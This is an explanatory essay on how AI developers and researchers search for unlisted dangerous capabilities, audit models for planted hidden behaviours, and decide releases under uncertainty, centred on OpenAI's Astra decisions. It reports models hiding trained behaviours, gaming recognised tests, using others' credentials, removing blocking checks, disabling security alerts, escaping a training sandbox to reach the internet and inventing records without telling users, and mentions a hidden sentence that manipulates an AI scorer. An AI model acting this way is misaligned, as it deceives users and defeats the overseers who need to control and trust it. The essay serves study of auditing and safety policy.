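The prediction fails where performance changes abruptly between neighbouring capabilities. If someone fine-tunes a model on one dangerous skill and its performance on neighbouring skills stays ordinary, ACE will predict ordinary performance on the dangerous skill too. Descriptions can also mislead, since explaining how a lock works and picking one sound alike but are different skills. ACE chooses only from the capabilities that the scientist listed, so it reduces the testing a long list needs but can't find what the list omits. It can still suggest where to look, because a result far from its prediction is a reason to explore related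 capabilities by hand.

### Agents that hunt for planted behaviour

Nobody knows how many unlisted behaviours an ordinary model has, so researchers test how well a search works by planting behaviours in a model and checking whether an investigator finds them.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. They also trained the models not to confess. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent had to name ten behaviours the model might have, and a separate model judged whether any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and set of tools.

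| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second model that wrote many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model that set up many conversations in which the target wrote the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second model that wrote many openings for the target's own answers | 51.6% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, a general auditing tool | 30.9% |
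| A way to push the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The improvement came from the second model, since the investigator did no better than with chat alone when it had to write the texts and openings itself. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools that produced good evidence in separate tests didn't help the investigator, because it used them too little, couldn't tell the evidence from noise or didn't draw the right conclusion.

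Success rates varied widely between behaviours. With chat alone, the investigator identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. With Petri's conversations, it found the animal welfare behaviour in 37 runs and the deference in 41. Petri started from a standard set of scenarios, largely about opportunities for sabotage, so its search still reflected what its designers had in mind, even though it had no list of behaviours to look for.

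Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool exposed more than 80% of the models that had learned it from documents describing it. The second model helped less with models that had learned from examples of the behaviour itself, and hardly at all when those models had been through the tougher of two kinds of training against confession. A behaviour that appears by accident is unlikely to come with documents describing it, so the results for models trained on examples are probably the better guide to real audits.

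The scoring was lenient about false findings, since a run counted as a success even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong. If each successful run contained one right guess, only about 6% of all guesses were right even with the best tool. In a real audit, somebody would have to check every guess. The investigator also knew there was something to find, which a real auditor doesn't.

Anthropic's earlier auditing agents had similarly mixed results. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that investigated a model with a known hidden flaw found it in 13% of runs. It often missed the flaw because it fixed on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Four independent runs would have done as well (1 − 0.87⁴ = 0.43), so the agents probably shared blind spots, or the pooling lost some correct findings. A second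 agent, which builds tests for a behaviour that a researcher has named, distinguished models with and without the behaviour in 88% of runs and failed mostly on a few subtle or rare behaviours. A third, built for open-ended exploration, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

These experiments mainly test how well investigators find a model's tendencies, which may appear in ordinary conversation. A dangerous skill is harder to find by chance, because the investigator has to set a task that requires it and supply the right tools.

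### Combining fixed tests, monitoring and auditing

OpenAI uses auditing agents that try to provoke misbehaviour, alongside two older methods: fixed tests for known problems, and monitoring during training and use. It described all three in *How we measure alignment* (December 2026).

Monitoring means searching records of real work for cases to investigate. In one case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent disabled security alerts because it thought the instruction covered them. A tester probably wouldn't have written that scenario in advance, because it arose from an unusual reading of a harmless instruction.

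Monitoring reveals only behaviour that users' requests prompt and that the monitors can recognise. Rare failures may take a long time to appear. If a safeguard blocks an action, OpenAI can't see what the model would have done next. Much of OpenAI's monitoring covers its own researchers, whose work differs from that of the public. To compare models on equal terms, OpenAI removes identifying details from past conversations and has several models continue from the same point. A separate model imitates the responses of any tools. Mistakes in the imitation can reveal to the model being tested that the situation is artificial, though OpenAI found that recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better.

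Monitoring is a poor way to discover a failure that would be disastrous the first time it happened. To look for such failures, OpenAI gives auditor agents a large computing budget and lets them change a task or its surroundings, observe how the model responds, and try again. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, trying to leave a restricted environment to recover lost data, and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

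If an audit reveals a gap in the fixed tests, OpenAI validates the finding and builds a new fixed test from it to check whether later models still have the problem. The fixed tests for GPT-6.2 include checks on whether agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents.

OpenAI claims that the three methods together provide stronger evidence than any one alone. This is plausible, since the methods miss different things, but outsiders can't judge the claim because OpenAI gives no figures for how many problems each method finds or how many audit findings turn out to be false. Audit findings also don't show how common a problem is in real use, and they depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, as the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна noted in *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*.

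### Estimating what a search has missed

A search produces a record of what it found and how often, and that record contains information about what it missed. The Good–Turing formula, which the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed, uses the types of behaviour that appeared exactly once:

chance that the next run reveals a new type ≈ types seen once / number of runs

Suppose an auditing team makes 400 independent runs, each of which shows one type of behaviour. It finds 60 types, and 24 of them appeared only once. The chance that the next run shows a new type is about 24/400, or 6%.

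This is because any of the 400 runs could have come last, and the last run would have revealed a new type only if no other run had shown that type. That is true of exactly 24 runs, the ones that showed the types seen once. If the next run is like the others, it has about a 24 in 400 chance of revealing a new type.

If the chance starts at 6%, another 100 runs would reveal slightly fewer than six new types, because the chance falls as the team finds more. With counts this small, the 6% could easily be wrong by two or three percentage points. The team can also apply the formula to dangerous types alone. If 3 of the 24 were dangerous, the chance that the next run reveals a new dangerous type is about 3/400, or 0.75%.

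The estimate depends on how the team defines a type. If the team merged the 60 types into eight broad families, each family might have appeared many times, and the estimate would then fall to zero even though the team had learned nothing new. The team should therefore fix its definitions before counting.

The runs must also be independent, so the formula doesn't suit automated capability discovery, in which the scientist sees earlier tasks and tries not to repeat them. Evaluators can instead look at how often the search finds something new. After 5,000 rounds with GPT-4o in both roles, about 20% of the proposals were still new, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign that the search had not exhausted GPT-4o's capabilities.

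A low estimate means only that more runs of the same kind would reveal little that is new. Like the rule of three, the formula covers only the conditions the team tested. If none of the 400 runs gave the model internet access, a behaviour that needs the internet could not have appeared, so the estimate does not account for it.

In Lu and colleagues' experiment with a second scientist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found more than twice as many kinds of task as GPT-4o had with the same subject, which shows how much a search can leave out. A falling estimate is a good reason to change the tools, the investigator or the conditions, but not to stop searching.

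### What companies commit to

Companies that search for unlisted risks seldom promise to do so. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk, published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025). The paper scored 12 companies' safety policies from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria that the researchers adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

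To score highly on finding unknown risks, a company must commit to a dedicated search for them before release. The search may cover entirely new areas of risk or new routes to harm within a known area. The policy must also describe the searchers' time, resources, access and expertise, and explain why these are adequate. A search by the company's own staff counts for 70% of the score and one by outsiders for 30%.

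Amazon scored 10% on unknown risks, G42 and NVIDIA scored 7%, and the other nine companies scored zero. A score of 10% means that a policy barely mentions the subject. A company that adopted the best practice in the group on each of the 65 criteria would have scored 54% overall, but only 10% on unknown risks.

The policies did somewhat better on finding new risks after release. Meta and Cohere scored 50% for having a process to do this, while nine of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. Meta also scored 75% for having a way to add what it finds to its risk assessment. But its process begins only when a model could carry out a threat scenario from start to finish, so it might miss a partial capability.

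The scores measure companies' written commitments, not what they do. Anthropic and OpenAI both scored zero on searching before release, although Anthropic had built its open-ended agent to assess Claude 4. A company can do excellent work it never promised, but it can also drop that work under commercial pressure without breaking its policy. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores involve judgement and that SaferAI helped to write G42's policy.

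Some of the policies have changed since the assessment, which covered version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026. Google DeepMind's newer Tracked Capability Levels add to its list but don't commit the company to searching beyond it. The clearest change is at OpenAI, which wrote in December 2026 that it plans to make adversarial auditing "a core source of evidence for our safety cases", though the plan sets no minimum amount of searching.

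### A safety argument that changes with each discovery

Stelling and colleagues also gave 11 of the 12 policies a score of zero for using red-teaming results to update the company's account of how harm could happen, and gave the twelfth 10%. A company could therefore discover a new danger and fix that one instance without revising its reasoning about safety.

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a safety case designed to be revised. A safety case consists of claims about the system, evidence such as test results, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. Aircraft and railway engineers can write most of this in advance, because they design the system to a specification and can analyse how each part might fail. AI developers, however, discover much of what a model can do only after training it. Lee and colleagues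 conclude that each discovery can change both what the safety case has to cover and the evidence for its existing claims.

Suppose a government agency uses an AI system to score bids for public contracts. One claim in its safety case is that the score depends only on the published criteria, and the evidence is that the system agreed with human experts on 500 past bids. A tester then discovers that a sentence hidden in a bid can raise its score. The agency could filter out such sentences and add one more test. In a discovery-driven safety case, it would also look for every claim that assumed bidders couldn't influence the scoring, and add a claim about deliberate manipulation. The 500 past bids are no evidence for the new claim, because none of those bidders was trying to manipulate an AI system. The agency would therefore gather new evidence and decide again whether the system was safe to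 use.

Lee and colleagues describe three tools to support this. The first updates the safety case after each round of testing, the second lets a government body or other independent reviewer check it, and the third stores approved versions so that auditors can trace what changed. These records are especially important when an organisation builds on another company's model, because that model may change without notice, and the organisation's evidence would then be about a version it no longer uses.

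This arrangement gives developers a perverse incentive to search less, because fewer discoveries make for a tidier safety case. A reviewer can guard against this if the safety case also records how many runs the team made, with which tools and investigators, and how many types of behaviour appeared only once. The reviewer could then calculate the Good–Turing estimate and see which conditions nobody had tried.

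## Rules for classifying systems that have been only partly observed

A reviewer who knows which conditions were not tested still has to classify the system in the meantime. The classification depends largely on the default, which is the category assigned when there isn't enough evidence to decide.

### What a missing entry means

In "On Closed World Data Bases" (1978), Raymond Reiter described the closed-world assumption, under which a computer treats a statement as false if it can't derive it from the data. For example, a traveller who finds no direct flight from Oslo to Lima in airline timetables can reasonably conclude that there isn't one, because airlines list all their flights. Under an open-world assumption, a missing entry means only that the answer is unknown, so a birdwatcher whose notebook contains no owls can't conclude that the wood has none.

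A closed-world safety rule counts a system as safe unless somebody has found it dangerous. Google DeepMind's policy comes close to this, since the company accepts a model's risk if evaluations don't indicate that the model has reached a listed level. Under an open-world rule, the same model stays undetermined until somebody produces positive evidence that it is safe. The closed-world rule works if the list of dangerous capabilities is complete, but a list of observed capabilities includes only those somebody has found and may leave out others.

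Reiter also showed that the closed-world assumption can contradict the data. Suppose an evaluator can prove from the logs that agent A or agent B broke into a server, but can't prove which. Under the closed-world assumption, the evaluator must clear both agents, although at least one is guilty. Reiter proved that this can't happen in databases limited to a simpler kind of statement, which excludes such either-or facts. Evaluators who watch a system of several models complete an attack often have this kind of fact, because they know that some part of the system was capable of it but not which part.

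Taken literally, the open-world rule leaves every AI system undetermined, even a spam filter, so it needs a standard for how much positive evidence is enough to classify a system.

### A classifier that can answer "none of these"

An ordinary image classifier trained on cats, dogs and horses will call a toaster a cat, a dog or a horse, because it has no other answers. Scheirer and colleagues (2013), in "Toward Open Set Recognition", studied classifiers that can reject an image as belonging to none of the classes they know. They measured how far a task goes beyond the training data with

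openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (target classes + testing classes))

Training classes are those the classifier learned from, target classes are those it should recognise, and testing classes are all those it is tested on. If it learns ten classes, should recognise the same ten and is tested on 30, the openness is 1 − √(20/40), or 0.29. If it is tested only on the ten it learned, the openness is zero.

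A simple classifier draws a boundary and assigns every item on one side to a class, however far the item is from any known example. Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from known examples "open space", and they penalise a classifier for assigning too much of it to the class. Their method adds a second boundary parallel to the first and assigns only the items between the two to the class.

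Many safety policies classify a model as safe if it scores below every threshold, even if it is unlike any model that people have studied. An open-set rule would also require the model to be similar to well-studied systems, and would otherwise classify it as undetermined. METR's template does this to a small extent, because it excludes models with special training on biological data from the safe group regardless of their scores.

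The analogy has limits. Nobody can calculate the openness of an AI safety test, because nobody knows how many kinds of capability a model might show in use. The classifier also needs a sensible measure of distance. A measure that compared one skill at a time would have placed the invented model N among familiar systems, because N matched one reference model's hacking skill and the other's autonomy.

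A third category, for undetermined models, is useful only if it changes what developers must do. If a developer may release an undetermined model without restrictions, the rule is still a closed-world rule, because in practice it treats a capability that nobody has observed as absent. Requiring developers to remove all doubt before release would block the model permanently, since some doubt will always remain. A workable rule has to specify which safeguards apply while the model is undetermined, who must resolve the question, and by when.

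### How much doubt is acceptable

Decision theory gives a standard for leaving the undetermined category. Let q be the probability that a system is dangerous after all the test results are in. Let M be the loss from a miss, which means calling a dangerous system safe, and F the loss from a false alarm, which means restricting a safe one. Calling the system safe costs qM on average, and restricting it costs (1 − q)F. Calling it safe is therefore better only if

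q < F / (F + M)

Suppose that 5% of systems of a certain kind are dangerous, and that tests catch 80% of the dangerous ones and never flag a safe one. Out of 1,000 such systems, 50 are dangerous. The tests catch 40 of these and miss 10, and all 950 safe systems pass. The chance that a system with a clean result is dangerous is then

q = 10 / (10 + 950) ≈ 1.04%

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the limit is 1/51, or about 2%, and the system passes. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the limit is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, and the same system fails on the same test results. The verdict changes when a miss is 95 times as bad.

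A clean result can therefore justify using a model to sort a school's email but not to manage a power grid. The source of the 5% also matters, because if 20% of such systems were dangerous, q would be 4.8% and the system would fail even at a ratio of 50. With the original 5% and a ratio of 1,000, the tests would have to catch more than 98.1% of dangerous systems for the system to pass. Kaur found that developers rarely report what percentage their tests catch.

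The same arithmetic shows when further testing is worthwhile. At a ratio of 1,000, the expected loss from restricting the system is 0.99F. A clean result on one more test that independently catches 80% of dangerous systems would lower q to 0.21%, which is still too high for release, so a tester who evaluated each test separately would stop too early. Clean results on two such tests would lower q to 0.04%, and the developer could then release the system. This would reduce the expected loss to about 0.42F, so the two tests are worth running if together they cost less than 0.57F, including the delay.

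### Repeating a test that misses the same systems

That calculation assumes that each run misses dangerous systems independently of the others. If the test misses 20% of dangerous systems by chance, another run will probably catch most of them. But another run will miss the same systems again if they need a tool that the test doesn't provide.

In both cases in the table, one run catches 80% of dangerous systems and misses 20%. In the last column, however, the test can't detect 15% of dangerous systems no matter how many times it is run, and only the other 5% are missed by chance.

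| Clean runs of the test | Chance of danger if misses are independent | Chance of danger if 15% of dangerous systems are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04% | 1.04% |
| 2 | 0.21% | 0.80% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 0.78% |
| Any larger number | approaches zero | stays at about 0.78% |

If some dangerous systems are invisible to a test, repeating that test can never bring the risk below the 0.1% limit. A different kind of test that caught 80% of those systems would reduce the risk to about 0.16%, a far larger reduction than a thousand more runs of the old test would achieve.

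Two tests that look different can still share a weakness. РБК-Україна, reporting on OpenAI's account of its methods, notes that models can recognise the patterns of repeated tests and adjust their answers to score better. A model that does this in one test may do it in the next, so testers can't simply multiply the two miss rates to get the chance that both tests miss a capability.

### What seven rules address, and what they cost

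Regulators and developers can choose among several rules for handling the remaining doubt. The table shows which reasons for missing a capability each rule addresses: too few trials, weak elicitation, an untested combination or an unlisted capability.

| Rule | Reason it mainly addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | Weak elicitation | Restricts harmless models near the threshold |
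| Expiry date | Weak elicitation that others later improve on | New tests of unchanged systems |
| Re-testing after changes | Untested combinations | Slower updates |
| Catch-all clause | Unlisted capabilities | Vague duties that are hard to enforce |
| Limits on affordances | Untested combinations | Loss of useful functions |
| Staged release | Too few trials, and some unlisted capabilities | Delay for people who would benefit |
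| Loss of status | Any of the four, once evidence appears | Disruption for users |

A margin and an expiry date work best together. Suppose a model scores 20 points below a danger threshold, and better prompts and scaffolding raise such scores by about three points a month. The margin would last between six and seven months, so the classification should expire before then. A sudden improvement like the one from Project Naptime would eliminate the margin at once, so the expiry date also needs an exception for major new methods.

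Developers still need a margin when they have tested a model at full strength. In its August 2026 update for GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that it assesses capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to get "an upper bound of capabilities". Maximum effort is a good choice for such tests, but the result is an upper bound only for the settings and tools that OpenAI tried.

Re-testing has to cover both the model and its scaffolding because, as OpenAI notes in its guidance on outside evaluations, both affect performance. A developer doesn't always have to repeat every test. For example, adding an eleventh tool to a system with ten creates ten new pairs of tools, so testers can concentrate on those and skip the 45 old pairs, unless the new tool makes the model better at using the others.

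Catch-all clauses are meant to cover dangers that aren't on any list. Anthropic's March 2025 policy required a compelling case that no threat it had left out posed a substantial risk. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer give persuasion as an obvious counterexample. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but left them out of its commitments because nobody understood the capability well enough.

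OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023), its policy for tracking catastrophic risks, listed persuasion as a risk and included a process for identifying unknown risks. The 2025 version dropped persuasion because OpenAI judged that it didn't meet the criteria for severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi called that reasoning entirely unpersuasive and reported that an evaluation by OpenAI's own o3 model recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. A process for identifying unknown risks doesn't help much if the company can also remove known risks from the list.

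Such a clause could instead require the developer to estimate the chance of an unlisted danger. If that chance were 0.5%, q would still be 0.5% even after perfect tests for everything on the list. The system could pass if a miss were 50 times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it were 1,000 times as bad. In the second case, the developer would have to reduce the harm itself, for instance by restricting what the system can access.

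One advantage of limiting a system's affordances is that nobody needs to know which combination is dangerous. Removing one of ten tools eliminates every combination that includes it, which is half of the 1,024 possible combinations. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains its leading models without live internet access.

But such a limit works only if the model can't get round it, which is another claim about what the model can't do. On 20 September 2026, a model in training used a configuration flaw to gain limited internet access. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (ITHome, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company has since built a control that stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment.

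In a staged release, the developer gives a system to a small group first. If 1,000 people make 100 requests each and nothing goes wrong, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.003% on the failure rate, far lower than most evaluations can establish. The early users may also happen to find something that nobody had listed. But if the developer has vetted them, they probably behave better than later users, and a flaw that only a determined attacker would exploit may stay hidden.

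Withdrawing a safe status can correct any kind of mistake, but only after somebody notices it. Under the EU Code, a provider whose reference model loses its status has six months to respond. Nobody can recall a model that the public has downloaded. The evidence also has to reach people who will act on it. In November 2026, OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to its internal systems, partly to find failures it hadn't anticipated. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

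Researchers doubted that the assessors had broad enough access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal chat. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who notices a danger that no test covers may well prefer to keep quiet. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

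### Two decisions made under doubt

Anthropic put a version of the open-world rule into practice when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. In "Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections", the company explained that it hadn't determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for ASL-3. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but couldn't do so for Opus 4, so it applied the stricter safeguards.

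The safeguards made the model's parameters harder to steal and were meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic expected them to cause refusals only on a narrow range of topics. This kept F, the loss from a false alarm, low, and when F is low, precaution is the better choice under the rule even if the danger is improbable. Anthropic left the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at the lower level because it believed it could still rule out the danger in that model, though Stein-Perlman criticised that reasoning.

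OpenAI moved towards the same default for hacking. In December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (2025), the company began to assume that new models could reach the "High" level of risk. The level above that is "Critical". A model reaches it in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things without human guidance:

- find previously unknown security holes of all severities in many well-protected real systems, and write working attacks for them
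- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. Before it had finished testing, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent.

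OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September, 25 days later. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known security holes. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed holes. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous leading model, and found and used two holes that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system.

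Under a closed-world rule, the stricter controls would have started on 1 September at the earliest. If OpenAI had been wrong on 7 August, it would have restricted work on one model unnecessarily for less than a month. It had good reason to think that missing a dangerous capability would be worse. During the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model responsible. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying "For AI, you should expect the unexpected," and attributes the lack of monitoring to an underestimate of what the model could do.

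OpenAI released Astra on 3 September despite its Critical designation because it judged the safeguards sufficient, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The argument for safety now relied on those safeguards rather than on the model's inability, but part of the new evidence was still a test in which Astra did nothing forbidden. OpenAI placed tempting but forbidden targets in a simulated hacking test. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. The comparison is encouraging, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of tests, so readers can't calculate how high Astra's true rate might be. If there were 100 tests, for example, it could be as high as 3%.

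Astra also refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker had an independent 8.5% chance of success on each attempt, they would have a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts. OpenAI therefore relies on further safeguards, such as separate classifiers and stricter limits for accounts that look risky.

OpenAI warned that the precautions may also interrupt users' legitimate work, including some unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that agencies and companies trying to fix their own weaknesses are among those affected.

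### How OpenAI's rewrite turned out

On 18 August, between the two announcements about Astra, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards during training as well as at release. By early December the company had changed much of its practice but apparently had not updated the framework. The latest published version seems to be *Preparedness Framework* (2025), from April of that year.

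The clearest change is that staff are now expected to pause an activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI also now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Previously it concentrated monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

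In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety reasoning before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify such practices. By November, a model needed one safety review to move from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI also held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

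The old categories remained in use. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November OpenAI gave a specialised hacking model the same rating as Astra and released it to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI's practice is stricter than it was in July, but outsiders have to piece the rules together from a series of posts. A company can also change a practice more quietly than it can change a published policy.

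### Who has to prove what

Collman and colleagues examined five company policies dated between December 2023 and March 2025, and they believe the policies put the burden of proof in the wrong place. Their main criticism is that the companies treat any risk they haven't identified as small enough to ignore. They wrote for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in which authors speak only for themselves.

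They illustrate this by adding the words they think are missing. Where Google DeepMind described safeguards for models "reaching" a dangerous level, they would write that the company has assessed the models as reaching it. The original wording doesn't allow for the possibility that a model has reached the level without anyone noticing.

They want developers to estimate the chance of failing to anticipate a dangerous capability, the chance of failing to detect one, the chance that no adequate safeguard exists, and the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. None of the five policies sets out a process for producing these estimates. NASA, by contrast, often publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop.

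The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that numerical limits on risk would be most directly linked to harm. It argues that aviation regulators can set such limits because they have long records and understand how aircraft fail, but AI has little history and may fail in new ways. The Forum therefore prefers to start with capability thresholds, which developers can use while estimates of risk remain uncertain. It concedes that these thresholds may miss how people use a system after release.

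Collman and colleagues reply that a poorly understood risk calls for a wide range of estimates, and that a guess is better than no number. The decision rule supports them on this point. A company that considers a miss 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm and releases its model without restrictions is acting as if q were below 0.01%, even if it never states that number. Stating it would let others dispute it, but readers may trust a published guess more than they should.

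Defenders of current practice also object that nobody can prove a capability absent, so a regulator who demanded proof would block useful systems along with dangerous ones. The losses would be real. OpenAI says its researchers used the November hacking model to find 81 unknown security holes in the Firefox browser that its developer, Mozilla, rated highly severe. Mozilla has begun to release fixes. Under a ban on models with that ability, the researchers could not have used the model to find those holes.

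This objection doesn't quite answer the critics, who ask for estimates, not proof. But they also predict that honest estimates would show continued development to be reckless, and they think that superintelligence built with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster. If a system has a 50% chance of being dangerous before testing, a clean result from tests that catch 80% of dangerous systems lowers that chance to 17%. Restriction is then better whenever a miss would do more than five times as much harm as a false alarm. Much of the dispute is therefore about the starting probability and the harm from each kind of error, so better tests for listed capabilities would settle only part of it.

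Another proposal is to judge a model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do with search engines and existing models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued for this standard in "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models". It seems fair when an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, since withholding the model would then do little good. But the baseline rises with each release. If ten successive models each raise the risk by 10%, every increase looks small, yet the total risk reaches about 2.6 times its original level. A fixed baseline, like the date in METR's template, avoids this problem. Marginal risk is also a poor guide for the most advanced model, which may have no comparable model to be measured against, and for a model that causes harm inside its developer's own systems before anyone outside can use it.

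OpenAI's leaders have since accepted part of the burden of proof. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a proposal from about 1 December 2026 by Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds, but they wouldn't have to prove that a capability is absent.

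Altman and Brockman suggest setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. According to *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026), Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity values and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. Until that is settled, each developer would decide for itself whether its model had reached a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough to continue.
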